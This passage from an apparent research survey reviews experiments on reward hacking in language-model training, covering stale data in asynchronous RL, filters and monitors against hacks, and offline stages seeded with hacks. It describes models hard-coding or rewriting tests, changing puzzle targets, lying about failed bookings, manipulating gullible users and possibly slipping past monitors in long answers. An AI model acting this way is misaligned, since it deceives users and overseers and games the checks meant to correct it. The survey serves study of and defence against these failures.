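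A checker's accuracy can also fall when the mix of answers changes, even if the checker stays the same. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell from about 44% at the start of training to about 2% at the end. An audit of the starting policy's answers would have missed this drop. In *Checking the Checkers*, a verifier caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but 17% of those from strong ones. Most of the paper's evidence comes from this kind of verifier, used outside reinforcement learning, so it treats such shifts as only a hypothesis for checkers that compare answers with a reference.

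Egashira and colleagues replaced a flawed checker with a perfect one on some of the training steps. A perfect check every 10 steps was enough to turn a stall into a delay, but preventing a collapse took one every 2 steps, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. The flawed checker was still used on all the other steps. In expert iteration, hundreds of updates can pass between corrections, but a single repair that permanently fixes the flaw before the next round could do more than many occasional checks.

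Such repairs can be cheap. According to the survey, an automated loop fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. Judge models are harder to repair. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, retraining judges on known trick phrases prevented all eight collapses they had caused, but a new search found phrases that still fooled the retrained judges 9–31% of the time.

### How old can the data be?

Stale data is a separate problem, and the evidence on it is much better. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with offline, semi-online and online versions of DPO, which differ in how often they refresh the model that writes the answers. The table shows accuracy on a set of mathematics problems and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests judged by GPT-4.

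| Training | Updates between refreshes | Mathematics | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | Too unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | Not tested | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% |

In mathematics, offline DPO achieved a little over half of the available improvement. Refreshing the data every 100 updates achieved all of it, and the small differences among the semi-online and online runs are within the margin of error. On open-ended requests, refreshing every 100 updates was unstable with the researchers' settings. Those runs used only 1,000 prompts, so 100 updates meant about three passes over the same answers. Refreshing every 5 or 10 updates worked about as well as refreshing after every update.

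Tang and colleagues found the same tolerance for somewhat old data in another way. Completely randomizing the order of their dataset removed most of the benefit of online training, but they also tried milder shuffles that kept each batch closer to its original place. Light shuffling made almost no difference, and the results got worse only after a fair amount of it.

### Lag in asynchronous training

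Many developers accept lag because avoiding it slows training. In synchronous training, every update has to wait for the slowest answer in the batch, while asynchronous training continues without it. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured 97 seconds per update for synchronous training and 26 seconds for asynchronous training on the same number of GPUs.

Asynchronous training saved time but lowered accuracy. Over 300 updates, the best average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 41.1% for synchronous training and 36.3% for asynchronous training. When the model could also run code over several turns, the gap widened, with scores of 45.1% and 29.2%.

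Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, varied the lag in GRPO training on mathematics. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters trained stably with no lag. It collapsed at around step 220 with a lag of 8 updates, around step 150 with a lag of 16, and around step 130 with a lag of 32, and none of these runs recovered. Larger models also scored lower with lag. At a lag of 16, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 48.0% on seven benchmarks, compared with 53.8% without lag.

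Reporting only the best checkpoint can hide a later collapse. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO at lags of 1 and 8. The best scores on a mathematics competition were close, at 31.3% and 30.2%, but the run with a lag of 8 later collapsed.

The difference in losses is probably part of the reason GRPO collapsed at a lag of 8 while DPO did well with refreshes every 100 updates, though the experiments also differ in many other ways. DPO's loss can be used on pairs of answers from any source, whereas GRPO's policy gradient is meant for answers from the current policy and needs a correction for answers from any other. Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only without lag, because the usual proof that the correction works doesn't carry over from PPO to GRPO.

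Some of the lag is avoidable. Li and colleagues split it into the updates that pass while the model is writing an answer and those that pass while the finished answer waits in a queue. If answers arrive faster than training can use them, the queue grows and the answers in it get older, but training doesn't get any faster. They therefore discard the surplus, starting with the stalest answers. This raised the two average scores to 41.3% and 47.9%, matching or beating synchronous training, at 28 seconds per update.

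They don't rank answers purely by age, because long answers to hard problems take the longest to write and would be discarded first. A strict age limit could also favor reward hacking, though they didn't test this, since hard-coding three expected outputs takes far fewer tokens than solving a difficult problem.

### Why ratios and clipping stop helping

Importance sampling should in principle correct for old data. If the current policy is twice as likely as the old one to write an answer, that answer counts double. But an answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios for its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the answer's weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and a few such answers would outweigh the rest of the batch.

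PPO and GRPO avoid these huge weights by using each token's own ratio, ρ. This ratio corrects for the old policy having sampled that token, but not for it having sampled the text before it. When the lag is small, the missing correction hardly matters because the two policies generate similar text.

Clipping has a similar weakness. Suppose a token had a probability of 10% when the old policy generated it, and the clipping limits on ρ are 0.8 and 1.2, which correspond to probabilities of 8% and 12%. Without lag, ρ starts at 1 for every new batch. With a lag of 16 updates, ρ may start outside those limits because the updates have already changed the token's probability.

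| Probability now | If the answer did better than expected | If the answer did worse than expected |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (ρ = 1.5) | No push | Pushed down with 1.5 times the usual weight |
| 10% (ρ = 1) | Pushed up | Pushed down |
| 5% (ρ = 0.5) | Pushed up with half the usual weight | No push |

The model therefore learns nothing from some of the old data, and other parts of it get too much weight. Clipping also never reverses changes already made to the model.

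Yang and colleagues point to a deeper problem with clipping, which depends only on the ratio for the token that the old policy sampled. Their guarantee of improvement depends on the distance between the two policies over the whole vocabulary, which equals half the average of |ρ − 1| over all the tokens the old policy might have sampled. If the sampled token had a probability of 10% and still does, its ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing, even if the new policy has completely redistributed the other 90% among the remaining tokens. Such a change is unlikely after one update but becomes a real possibility after many.

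The ratio can also move without lag, because the software that writes answers and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights. The number of updates therefore only roughly indicates how far the data has drifted. Yang and colleagues' fix uses the measured ratios and tightens the clipping limit for the 10% of tokens with the largest mismatch. Its best version, which was combined with two other stabilizing techniques, scored 35.8% at a lag of 1 and 34.8% at a lag of 8, without a collapse.

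Xu and colleagues found a warning sign of collapse in the gradients. Consecutive gradients pointed in nearly unrelated directions in synchronous training but started to line up when there was lag. At a lag of 16, this began around step 80, about 70 steps before the collapse. Their explanation is that stale batches keep pushing the policy in a direction it has already moved, so it overshoots.

The method shrinks the part of each gradient that repeats the previous one, and skips the update if the two gradients are too similar. At a lag of 16, this brought average accuracy to within about half a point of synchronous training for all four models tested. This is decent evidence that the repetition helps cause the collapse.

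### Does lag change reward hacking?

None of these experiments measured how reward hacking varies with lag. Most of them trained on mathematics problems with known answers and reported accuracy and stability. The collapses that Xu and colleagues saw weren't reward hacking, because the training reward fell along with the accuracy, whereas a model that had found an exploit would have kept its reward high.

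Lanchantin and colleagues came closest. Their reward model for open-ended requests scored longer answers higher, and answers generally grew longer during both online and semi-online training. To counter this, they used a length-adjusted reward to choose which checkpoint to keep. They didn't test whether answers grew more slowly when the data was older.

Ordinary amounts of lag may make little difference. Lag delays the feedback that lets an exploit spread, because when an exploit becomes more common, the training data reflects this only later. But with a lag of 16, a run of 1,000 updates still has time for about 60 of these feedback cycles. Refreshing every 100 updates leaves time for about ten, twice the number of best-of-16 rounds that the one-in-a-million exploit needed to take over. This comparison is rough, because each cycle may amplify an exploit less than a round of best-of-16 does.

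An experiment on this would also have to distinguish safety from failure to learn. A run that collapses at step 130 may never find an exploit, in which case its low rate of hacking would not be evidence in favor of lag. Comparing runs at the same true accuracy would avoid that mistake.

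## Can filtering keep reward hacking out of the training data?

A filter can remove most reward hacking from a dataset, but only if it uses information that the proxy reward lacks. Even removing every hack may not prevent a model from learning to hack. In one experiment, models learned to hack from answers that were all honest, apparently because the reasoning in those answers repeatedly discussed the tests.

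### What the proxy reward can't remove

A successful hack has a high proxy reward by definition, so a filter that keeps high-scoring answers will keep it. In the median example, filtering on the three tests raises the hard-coded program's share from one in eight to one in two. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying reward hacking, follows the common practice of keeping every answer with a proxy reward of 1, which left 15,599 of about 16,000 answers.

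Filtering more strictly by score can make the training data worse. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies a method in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores them. Before training, the researchers sorted the student's answers into ten equal groups by the teacher's score. In one setup, the higher-scoring groups contained more correct answers. In a setup with Qwen3-4B, they contained fewer, and training amplified rare faulty answers that the teacher scored highly. Larger teachers from the same family, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, led to a similar failure.

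A second filter therefore needs its own evidence, such as a hidden test or a person reading the code. If half the passing programs are hard-coded, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly rejects 10% of the legitimate ones would reduce the hard-coded share to 10%.

If developers sample and train repeatedly, it also matters which hacks the filter misses. For the same one-in-a-million exploit, suppose developers use best-of-16 selection and a filter that catches 90% of hacks and never rejects an honest answer. The filter might miss hacks at random, or it might always miss one kind that makes up a tenth of them.

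| Filter | Exploit after one round | Exploit after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0016% | 65% |
| Misses a random 10% of hacks | 0.00016% | 0.001% |
| Always misses one kind of hack | 0.00016% | 10% |

After one round, the two filters are equally good. After five, the filter with a blind spot lets through about 10,000 times as many hacks as the other, all of them hacks it can't detect. A filter's average catch rate is enough for a developer who samples once, but a developer who keeps sampling needs to know which hacks the filter misses.

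### Hacking learned from honest answers

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) tested whether a dataset with no hacks is safe to train on. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems with the test cases included in the prompt. One test in each problem was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by special-casing that input, which counted as a hack.

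The data came from three steps:

1. Sample ten answers per problem with a system prompt telling the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. The model hacked 28% of the time.
2. Use a judge model to label the hacks, and keep one honest answer at random for each problem that had any.
3. Delete the system prompt and train the model to imitate the kept answers.

The final dataset had 146 answers, few enough to check many of them by hand. Azarbal found and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. The team had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, which needed no judge to identify the hacks.

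After training, the model hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same type. When the team left the system prompt in during training, the model hacked less often.

This probably happened because the filter checked only the final program, while the imitation loss covers every token, including the reasoning before the program. Half of the kept answers mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. One answer included reasoning about whether to "build a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations", followed by a correct function. Training left out the system prompt, so the model was learning to reason this way without being told to.

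Subliminal learning is another possible cause. A model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the text seems unrelated to that trait, mainly when the two share a base model. To test this, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which both already hacked at high rates. In every model, deleting the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. The effect therefore can't be purely subliminal, though it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini. Azarbal later wrote that both causes probably contributed.

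The drops in the two GPT-4.1 models make sense if training on these answers has two opposite effects. It teaches a model to think about hacking, which changes little if the model already does, and it teaches the model to finish with an honest program.

Readers of the post raised several objections:

- The reasoning might be so suspicious that the result is unsurprising. Azarbal sampled ten answers and judged two clearly suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.
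- The filter might have removed the problems where hacking comes naturally, leaving only ones where the model talks about hacking and then doesn't do it. Sampling ten answers per problem largely deals with this, since a problem that the model hacks 80% of the time still has an 89% chance of giving at least one honest answer.
- The post says that honest answers with the prompt deleted caused nearly as much hacking as normal training on nothing but hacks. But the normal training kept the system prompt, so the model could learn to hack only when told to. A fairer comparison is training on hacks with the prompt deleted, which caused the most hacking of all.
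- The post describes the training and test problems as identically distributed. A commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* pointed out that the filter itself creates a difference, because it removes hacks during training but not during testing.

The third objection seems right, and it weakens the post's most striking claim but not its main result. The fourth applies to any filtered dataset, so it helps explain the result but doesn't make it less relevant. Training on the programs without the reasoning would be a more useful test. If the extra hacking disappeared, developers could avoid the problem by also filtering the reasoning or by deleting it. Azarbal agreed that this test would be valuable.

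The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why the most advanced models hack today. But it is a risk in offline training, where one team may generate data with an elaborate prompt and another may train on it with a plain one. Ordinary online training computes the loss under the same prompt that produced the answer.

Text can affect reward hacking even if it contains no attempt at the task. Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. This training could raise or lower the amount of hacking, depending on whether the documents described Claude as a model that hacks or one that never does.

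Changing the prompt between generation and training could also help the developer. Azarbal has since worked on a method called recontextualization, which generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then trains the model on them under a prompt that tolerates it. The hope is that the model learns to behave well even when the prompt tolerates misbehavior. Azarbal contrasts this with inoculation prompting, which uses a prompt that invites bad behavior during both generation and training. Recontextualization makes the training off-policy because the model learns from answers written under a different prompt.

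### Manipulation aimed at a few users

When users provide the reward, some users may be easier to exploit than others, whereas a coding test misses the same hacks for everyone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers labelled good or bad rather than from pairs.

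In each round, the latest policy held 160 conversations per environment with a language model playing the user. The simulated user rated the replies from 1 to 10. The policy was then trained for one pass on the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as positive examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as negative ones. This procedure has the same structure as expert iteration.

The conversations covered four situations:

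- a user seeking therapy-style support for a problem such as gambling
- a user making a booking with a tool that always fails
- a user deciding whether to try something harmful
- a user asking about politics

The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had gone through safety training and behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds it was encouraging harmful habits, saying that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreeing with extreme political views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

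The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give it to those users, whose profiles described them as gullible, and to respond appropriately to everyone else. In a version where half the users were exploitable, it even learned to identify them by their favorite color. When the opening messages contained no clue to the user's type, the model had to infer it from the conversation, and it behaved harmfully with 75% of exploitable users and 20% of the others.

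Selecting the top conversations may help explain why 2% was enough. If exploitable users give the highest ratings, and all their conversations rank in the top sixteenth, those conversations make up 32% of the positive examples.

Williams and colleagues tried using a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before training. This judge had independent information because it assessed the reply itself rather than the user's reaction. They tried a general question about harm, a list of written principles, a five-point scale with a strict cutoff, and a version that turned vetoed conversations into negative examples. The filters often reduced harmful behavior, but none was clearly the best.

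In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often failed to flag this as harmful, so it worked like the blind-spot filter in the table above.

Filtering failed differently in the therapy and political tasks. The judge removed much of the harmful behavior from the training data, but the model still learned to be harmful from the borderline conversations that remained. The best-of-n cap doesn't prevent this kind of generalization.

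*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports a similar spread from minor to more serious hacks. After fine-tuning on hacks that caused minor harm, the rate of successful hacking on tasks involving serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The training deliberately taught hacking, so the result doesn't show what a few stray examples would do. The tasks were also synthetic and similar in structure. Still, the result suggests that a filter shouldn't ignore hacks just because they look harmless.

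Diluting the data with standard safety examples didn't work well either. Williams and colleagues mixed them into every training round, at up to 75% of the data, but the harmful behavior fell only a little. The models' scores on safety benchmarks still improved, which could give developers false confidence.

Before choosing KTO, Williams and colleagues used a form of expert iteration that imitated only the best conversations. The results were similar, though training converged more slowly and less reliably. They report no numbers for this version, so it's weak evidence about how much safer imitation might be. A slower method presumably also takes longer to learn what users legitimately want. The team expects manipulation with any method because they attribute it to imperfect feedback.

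These experiments used simulated users, and some of the setups were artificial. The booking tool failed every time, which a real one wouldn't, and the researchers themselves call it unrealistic that harmful actions reliably led to better ratings. The experiments show that targeted manipulation can emerge from training in rounds, but not how common it would be.

### How the samples are generated

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, compared two ways of generating samples for expert iteration with GPT-4o-mini, using the same budget of output tokens for each. In the standard method, the model made one attempt at each task. In the other, it could make up to five, seeing its reward and reflecting on it after each failed attempt. Both methods then trained the model on the attempts that scored above a threshold.

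Specification gaming (here roughly the same as reward hacking) spread further to new tasks when the model could reflect, though the most serious forms remained very rare. The tasks were built so that only gaming earned a high reward, and each version had only three runs. The researchers caution against drawing conclusions about full-scale training from such small experiments.

The case for offline data still has a gap, because the best-of-n cap assumes that each answer is sampled independently from the reference policy. If the model sees its score and tries again, its later attempts come from a different distribution, and an exploit that was almost impossible to find in one attempt may become much easier to find. The entire search for exploits can happen while the data is being generated, before any updates to the model.

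### Filtering by gradient

Some filters do recover honest performance. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), Wang, Pham and colleagues present GRIFT, which filters answers by how the model would change if trained on them. The method is based on the idea that honest solutions and shortcuts change a model's parameters in different directions, even if the written reasoning looks equally plausible.

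For each answer, GRIFT computes the gradient of the imitation loss on small adapters added to five layers of the network. It compresses the gradient into a short vector of length 1, the fingerprint. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts all the fingerprints into two groups. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, reads the 16 answers nearest the center of each group and decides which group contains the hacks. If d₁ and d₂ are an answer's squared distances from the centers of the hacking and honest groups, its hacking score is

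exp(−d₁) / [exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂)].

The score is one half when the answer is equally far from both centers, and higher when the answer is closer to the hacks. GRIFT therefore needs labels for only 32 answers, but it works only if the two kinds of answer fall into separate groups.

The tests used mathematics and programming problems with a disguised hint in the prompt, plus multiple-choice logic questions that a model could get right by guessing. Wang and colleagues compared GRIFT with a judge model that reads the reasoning, and with TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short at different points to see how early the model can earn the reward. On F1, a measure that combines missed hacks and false alarms, GRIFT scored about 80% on programming, TRACE about 60% and the judge about 10%. TRACE and the judge used no labels, which gives GRIFT some advantage. But in mathematics, GRIFT also beat a classifier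 trained with labels on the model's internal activations at most stages of training.

The researchers stopped an online run of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model before hacking became dominant and sampled new answers from that checkpoint. They kept the ones with correct final answers, filtered those with GRIFT, and trained by imitation on what remained. In the table, honest accuracy is the share of answers that stay correct when the hint is wrong. Hint gain is the extra accuracy, in percentage points, when the hint is right, and is a rough measure of hacking.

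| Training | Mathematics: honest accuracy | Mathematics: hint gain | Programming: honest accuracy | Programming: hint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, no hints in the data | 48.4% | – | 36.5% | – |
| Online, with hints | 5.7% | 62 | 16.2% | 66 |
| Early checkpoint | 30.5% | 12 | 19.6% | 30 |
| Then imitation, random selection | 32.0% | 14 | 15.9% | 39 |
| Then imitation, TRACE filter | 35.0% | 12 | 15.4% | 52 |
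| Then imitation, GRIFT filter | 37.1% | 9 | 23.3% | 10 |

GRIFT gave the best honest accuracy of the three filters in both subjects, and it cut the hint gain in programming by about two thirds. In mathematics, 88% of the answers it kept were honest, compared with 71% for TRACE. On the logic questions, accuracy rose from 45.6% at the early checkpoint to 53.5% with GRIFT, 50.4% with TRACE and 48.3% with random selection.

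The filter still recovered only part of the loss. In mathematics, it closed a little over a third of the gap with training on data without hints, and in programming it closed about a fifth. It works best early, because once more than 90% of answers are hacks, the clustering tends to split them into two more even groups and detection gets worse.

The random-selection row is ordinary filtered imitation, so it comes close to the missing comparison with online training on the same exploitable reward. In mathematics, filtered imitation kept 32.0% honest accuracy, while continued online training fell to 5.7%. But the online run also raised accuracy with hints, which is roughly its proxy reward, to 67.9%, compared with 45.8% for imitation. The programming results look worse for imitation, because both methods ended at about 16% honest accuracy even though accuracy with hints reached only 54.6% under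 imitation, compared with 81.9% online. These single comparisons aren't enough to determine which method hacks more at equal proxy reward, but they don't support the idea that imitation is safe without a good filter.

*IR³* (2026) proposes a different source of independent information. It splits a learned reward into a clean part and a part that rewards hacking, then offers four ways to use the split. Three of them train with PPO. The fourth takes less compute: it keeps answers that score well on the clean part and poorly on the other, then fine-tunes the model to imitate them.

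### Screening inside an online run

Developers can also filter during online training, by checking each batch of answers before updating the model on it. An open-source benchmark compares two ways of handling suspicious answers, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and LeetCode programming problems. Screening removes a suspicious answer from the update, while a penalty keeps it but subtracts from its reward.

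The environment has one loophole, which lets a program replace the function that tests it. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. Under GRPO with no intervention, it found the loophole after 80–100 steps, and by the end of training it hacked in 79% of its answers on the evaluation problems.

The benchmark used several monitors to identify hacks, including one with access to the true labels, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations), and a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Each combination had three runs.

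| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe | No run learned to hack | One run in three learned to hack |
| Judge model | No run exceeded 20% hacking | Two runs in three learned to hack |

With true labels, both methods also produced models that coded better than those trained in an environment without the loophole. This surprised the researchers, who wondered whether models in that environment wasted effort on similar tricks that couldn't work there. Preventing hacking need not reduce performance if the monitor is accurate enough. Less accurate monitors did reduce coding performance, slightly more with penalties than with screening.

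A small amount of hacking survived perfect screening, which resembles the perfect-labels result. Some answers solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function. These didn't count as hacks, so they stayed in the training data, and the model gradually replaced the function more often. A penalty worked better, presumably because it made hacks less likely instead of just ignoring them.

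Filtered imitation can only screen out reward hacks. DPO and KTO can also train on the hacks as negative examples, though Williams and colleagues found no clear advantage in doing so.

A penalty can also fail if it's too small. In the benchmark, an answer earned 0.5 for correct formatting and 3 more for passing. The penalty was 3, so a hack that the monitor caught still earned 0.5, and one that it missed earned 3.5. A monitor that catches 90% of hacks therefore leaves them with an average reward of

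0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

That is still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, so training favors hacking on problems the model can't solve. For this reason, hacking increased sharply in one of three runs with a simulated 90% accurate monitor. A penalty of 4 would lower the average to −0.1, but it would also punish honest answers more severely when the monitor mistook them for hacks.

The probe did better than that monitor despite being only about 80% accurate. Accuracy counts false alarms and missed hacks equally, but a missed hack is more dangerous here. The judge model was right only about half the time, yet it caught 85–95% of hacks. Used as a penalty, it protected all three runs. Used as a screen, it removed so many honest answers that the few hacks it missed had a large influence on the update.

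In the runs where hacking rose sharply, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points over training. In one run, the average answer grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much worse at recognizing hacks in long answers. There were too few such runs to prove that the model had learned to avoid detection, but online training rewards any change that helps a hack evade the monitor. In a single round of filtered imitation, the model writes all its answers before the filter can influence it, so the filter's accuracy on that batch can't decline during training.

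## Does an offline first stage make later online training safer?

Whether an offline first stage makes later online training safer depends mostly on the data. In the clearest experiment so far, offline data containing about 1% hacks led several models to hack during later online training. The same data without the hacks did not have this effect in the one model tested. It is less clear whether clean offline data can protect a model that would otherwise learn to hack.

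### How developers order the stages

Most models go through both offline and online training, so developers seldom have to choose between them. OpenAI first trained InstructGPT (2022) to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then trained it online against a reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the standard pipeline. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) was also trained by imitation before reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 established this combination as the dominant approach for reasoning models.

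Recent technical reports show more variety after the first stage. The table compares *Olmo 3* (2025), *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | First | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
| Apertus 1.5 | Imitation, in two stages | Reinforcement learning | DPO, then alignment with a charter |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Imitation | GRPO, separately for each specialist model | On-policy distillation |

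On-policy distillation, where a teacher model scores the student model's own answers, is also online training. *GLM-5* (2026) uses it as the last training stage, while *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) uses it between imitation and reinforcement learning.

Developers choose the order of these stages mainly for performance. The Olmo team ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model, starting either from imitation alone or from imitation followed by DPO. Starting from the version with DPO gave consistently better results.

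The order of the stages could also affect safety, because online training starts with whatever habits the offline stage leaves behind. In the earlier idealized example with a step size of 0.01, an exploit that began in one in a million answers took about 1,400 steps to reach half of them. If the offline stage raises that starting rate to 1%, the exploit takes about 460 steps, roughly a third as many. But an offline stage can also teach honest solutions, which leaves fewer prompts where the model can pass only by cheating.

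### About 190 hacks among 15,599 examples

*Countdown-Code* tests what happens when a few hacks get into the offline data. In the number game Countdown, a player uses arithmetic to combine a few given numbers into a target, using each number once. The model receives two Python files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other contains the test that checks the answer. The model must return both files.

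The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test accepts the returned answer. The true reward checks the answer against the original numbers, target and rules, and the researchers never used it in online training. A model can cheat by rewriting the test so that it always passes, or by changing the problem. One model had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, got 175 instead, and changed the target to match.

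For the offline stage, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example solutions. It sometimes cheated without being asked to when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers kept the 15,599 examples with a proxy reward of 1, including roughly 190 hacks (about 1.2%). They trained models to imitate these examples for five passes, then trained the models with GRPO on new puzzles.

The experiment used eight models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When they went straight to GRPO, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The six resistant models then went through the imitation stage before GRPO, and two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reached hacking rates of 80–90% during GRPO. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most likely token, and 85.0% of the time with ordinary sampling.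 Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

The models hardly ever hacked right after the imitation stage, so a developer who tested them then would probably have seen nothing wrong.

A control experiment shows that the hacks in the data caused the problem, not imitation itself. The researchers removed every hack, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the remaining data, and ran the same GRPO training. Hacking stayed near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any version they tried. The filter used the true reward, the kind of independent information a filter needs.

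However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't learn to hack without the imitation stage either, so the control shows that clean data did no harm, but not that it protected the model. Testing for protection would require giving clean data to one of the two models that learned to hack on their own.

### Does the share of hacks matter?

The researchers also varied the share of hacks in a set of 2,000 examples by replacing honest examples with hacks. The table shows roughly where the hacking rate settled during GRPO.

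| Model | 5% hacks | 10% or 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

In all three models, hacking rose more slowly when 5% of the training examples were hacks than when the share was larger. The proportion of hacks seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B's hacking rate stayed below 20% after training on the full dataset, which had about 190 hacks, but reached about 80% after training on 2,000 examples with only 100 hacks. The full dataset also contained far more honest examples.

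The result for Qwen2.5-3B is more surprising. This model hacked about 60% of the time after GRPO alone, but settled at about 19% when GRPO followed an offline stage with 5% contaminated data. Even a contaminated offline stage may have made later training safer, possibly because the model had learned to solve more puzzles without hacking. This is weak evidence because the two figures come from different evaluations, but the possibility is worth testing properly.

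The offline data also seems to affect how models cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had imitated o4-mini, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had only gone through GRPO, always changed the target. The researchers conclude that imitation teaches a particular way of cheating. That is plausible, since o4-mini's hacks included tampering with the test, but the models also differ in size.

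Hacking also increased on other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the researchers measured the share of hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this share rose from 3% before either stage to 38% after both. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after imitation and reached 17% only after GRPO. Most of these hacks hard-coded the visible tests rather than rewriting the test file. A judge model identified the hacks, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

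The environment makes cheating unusually easy. The model is asked for edited versions of both files and told it will be rewarded only if the test passes, which it could interpret as permission to cheat. A developer can prevent this by making the test file read-only, as the researchers recommend. But hacks could realistically get into other training data the way they did here. Apertus 1.5, for example, was trained partly on reasoning written by other models, though its developers selected tool-use examples whose results had been verified by running them.

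### Why a bad start sometimes fades

Online training doesn't always amplify hacks that the model has already learned. In the MBPP experiment mentioned earlier, from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), the models wrote wrong programs that the leaky tests accepted even before GRPO. During GRPO, the share of such programs stayed flat in two models and fell in a third.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest an explanation for the disagreement. They trained a tiny network of about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. In the offline stage, 3% of the training target was planted wrong answers, which the checker for the online stage also accepted. Li and colleagues kept the number of accepted wrong answers per problem fixed, but varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

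Before online training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. Online training reduced this share to 2.5% when each planted answer worked on only one problem. When a single planted answer worked on every problem, the share rose to an average of 16.0%, but the rise came from one run out of ten that reached 56%, and the median was 11%. When the learning rate was tripled, however, hacking increased in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

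The network uses the same parameters for every problem, so accepting an answer on any one problem makes that answer more likely on all of them, and rejecting it makes it less likely. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems that shared an exploit no longer made a difference.

This explanation fits both of the larger experiments. Rewriting the test file works on every Countdown puzzle, while a bug that slips past the tests for one MBPP problem will probably fail on most others. The paper presents the explanation only as a hypothesis, but if it holds for real language models, developers should worry most about offline examples of tricks that work everywhere, such as tampering with a grader.

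### Clean-looking data can still cause trouble

An offline stage can also introduce bad behavior that no single training example shows. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B by how often it gave up a correct answer when a user objected. The rate was 12% after imitation. DPO, which gave Olmo 3 a better start for reinforcement learning, raised the rate to 32%, and it stayed about the same through reinforcement learning.

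For half of the DPO pairs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the preferred answers and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answers. The larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often, and DPO seems to have picked up this difference, although the data contained no examples of a model giving in. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on these pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time, but only 0.6% of the time when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Training to imitate the preferred answers raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples barely helped.

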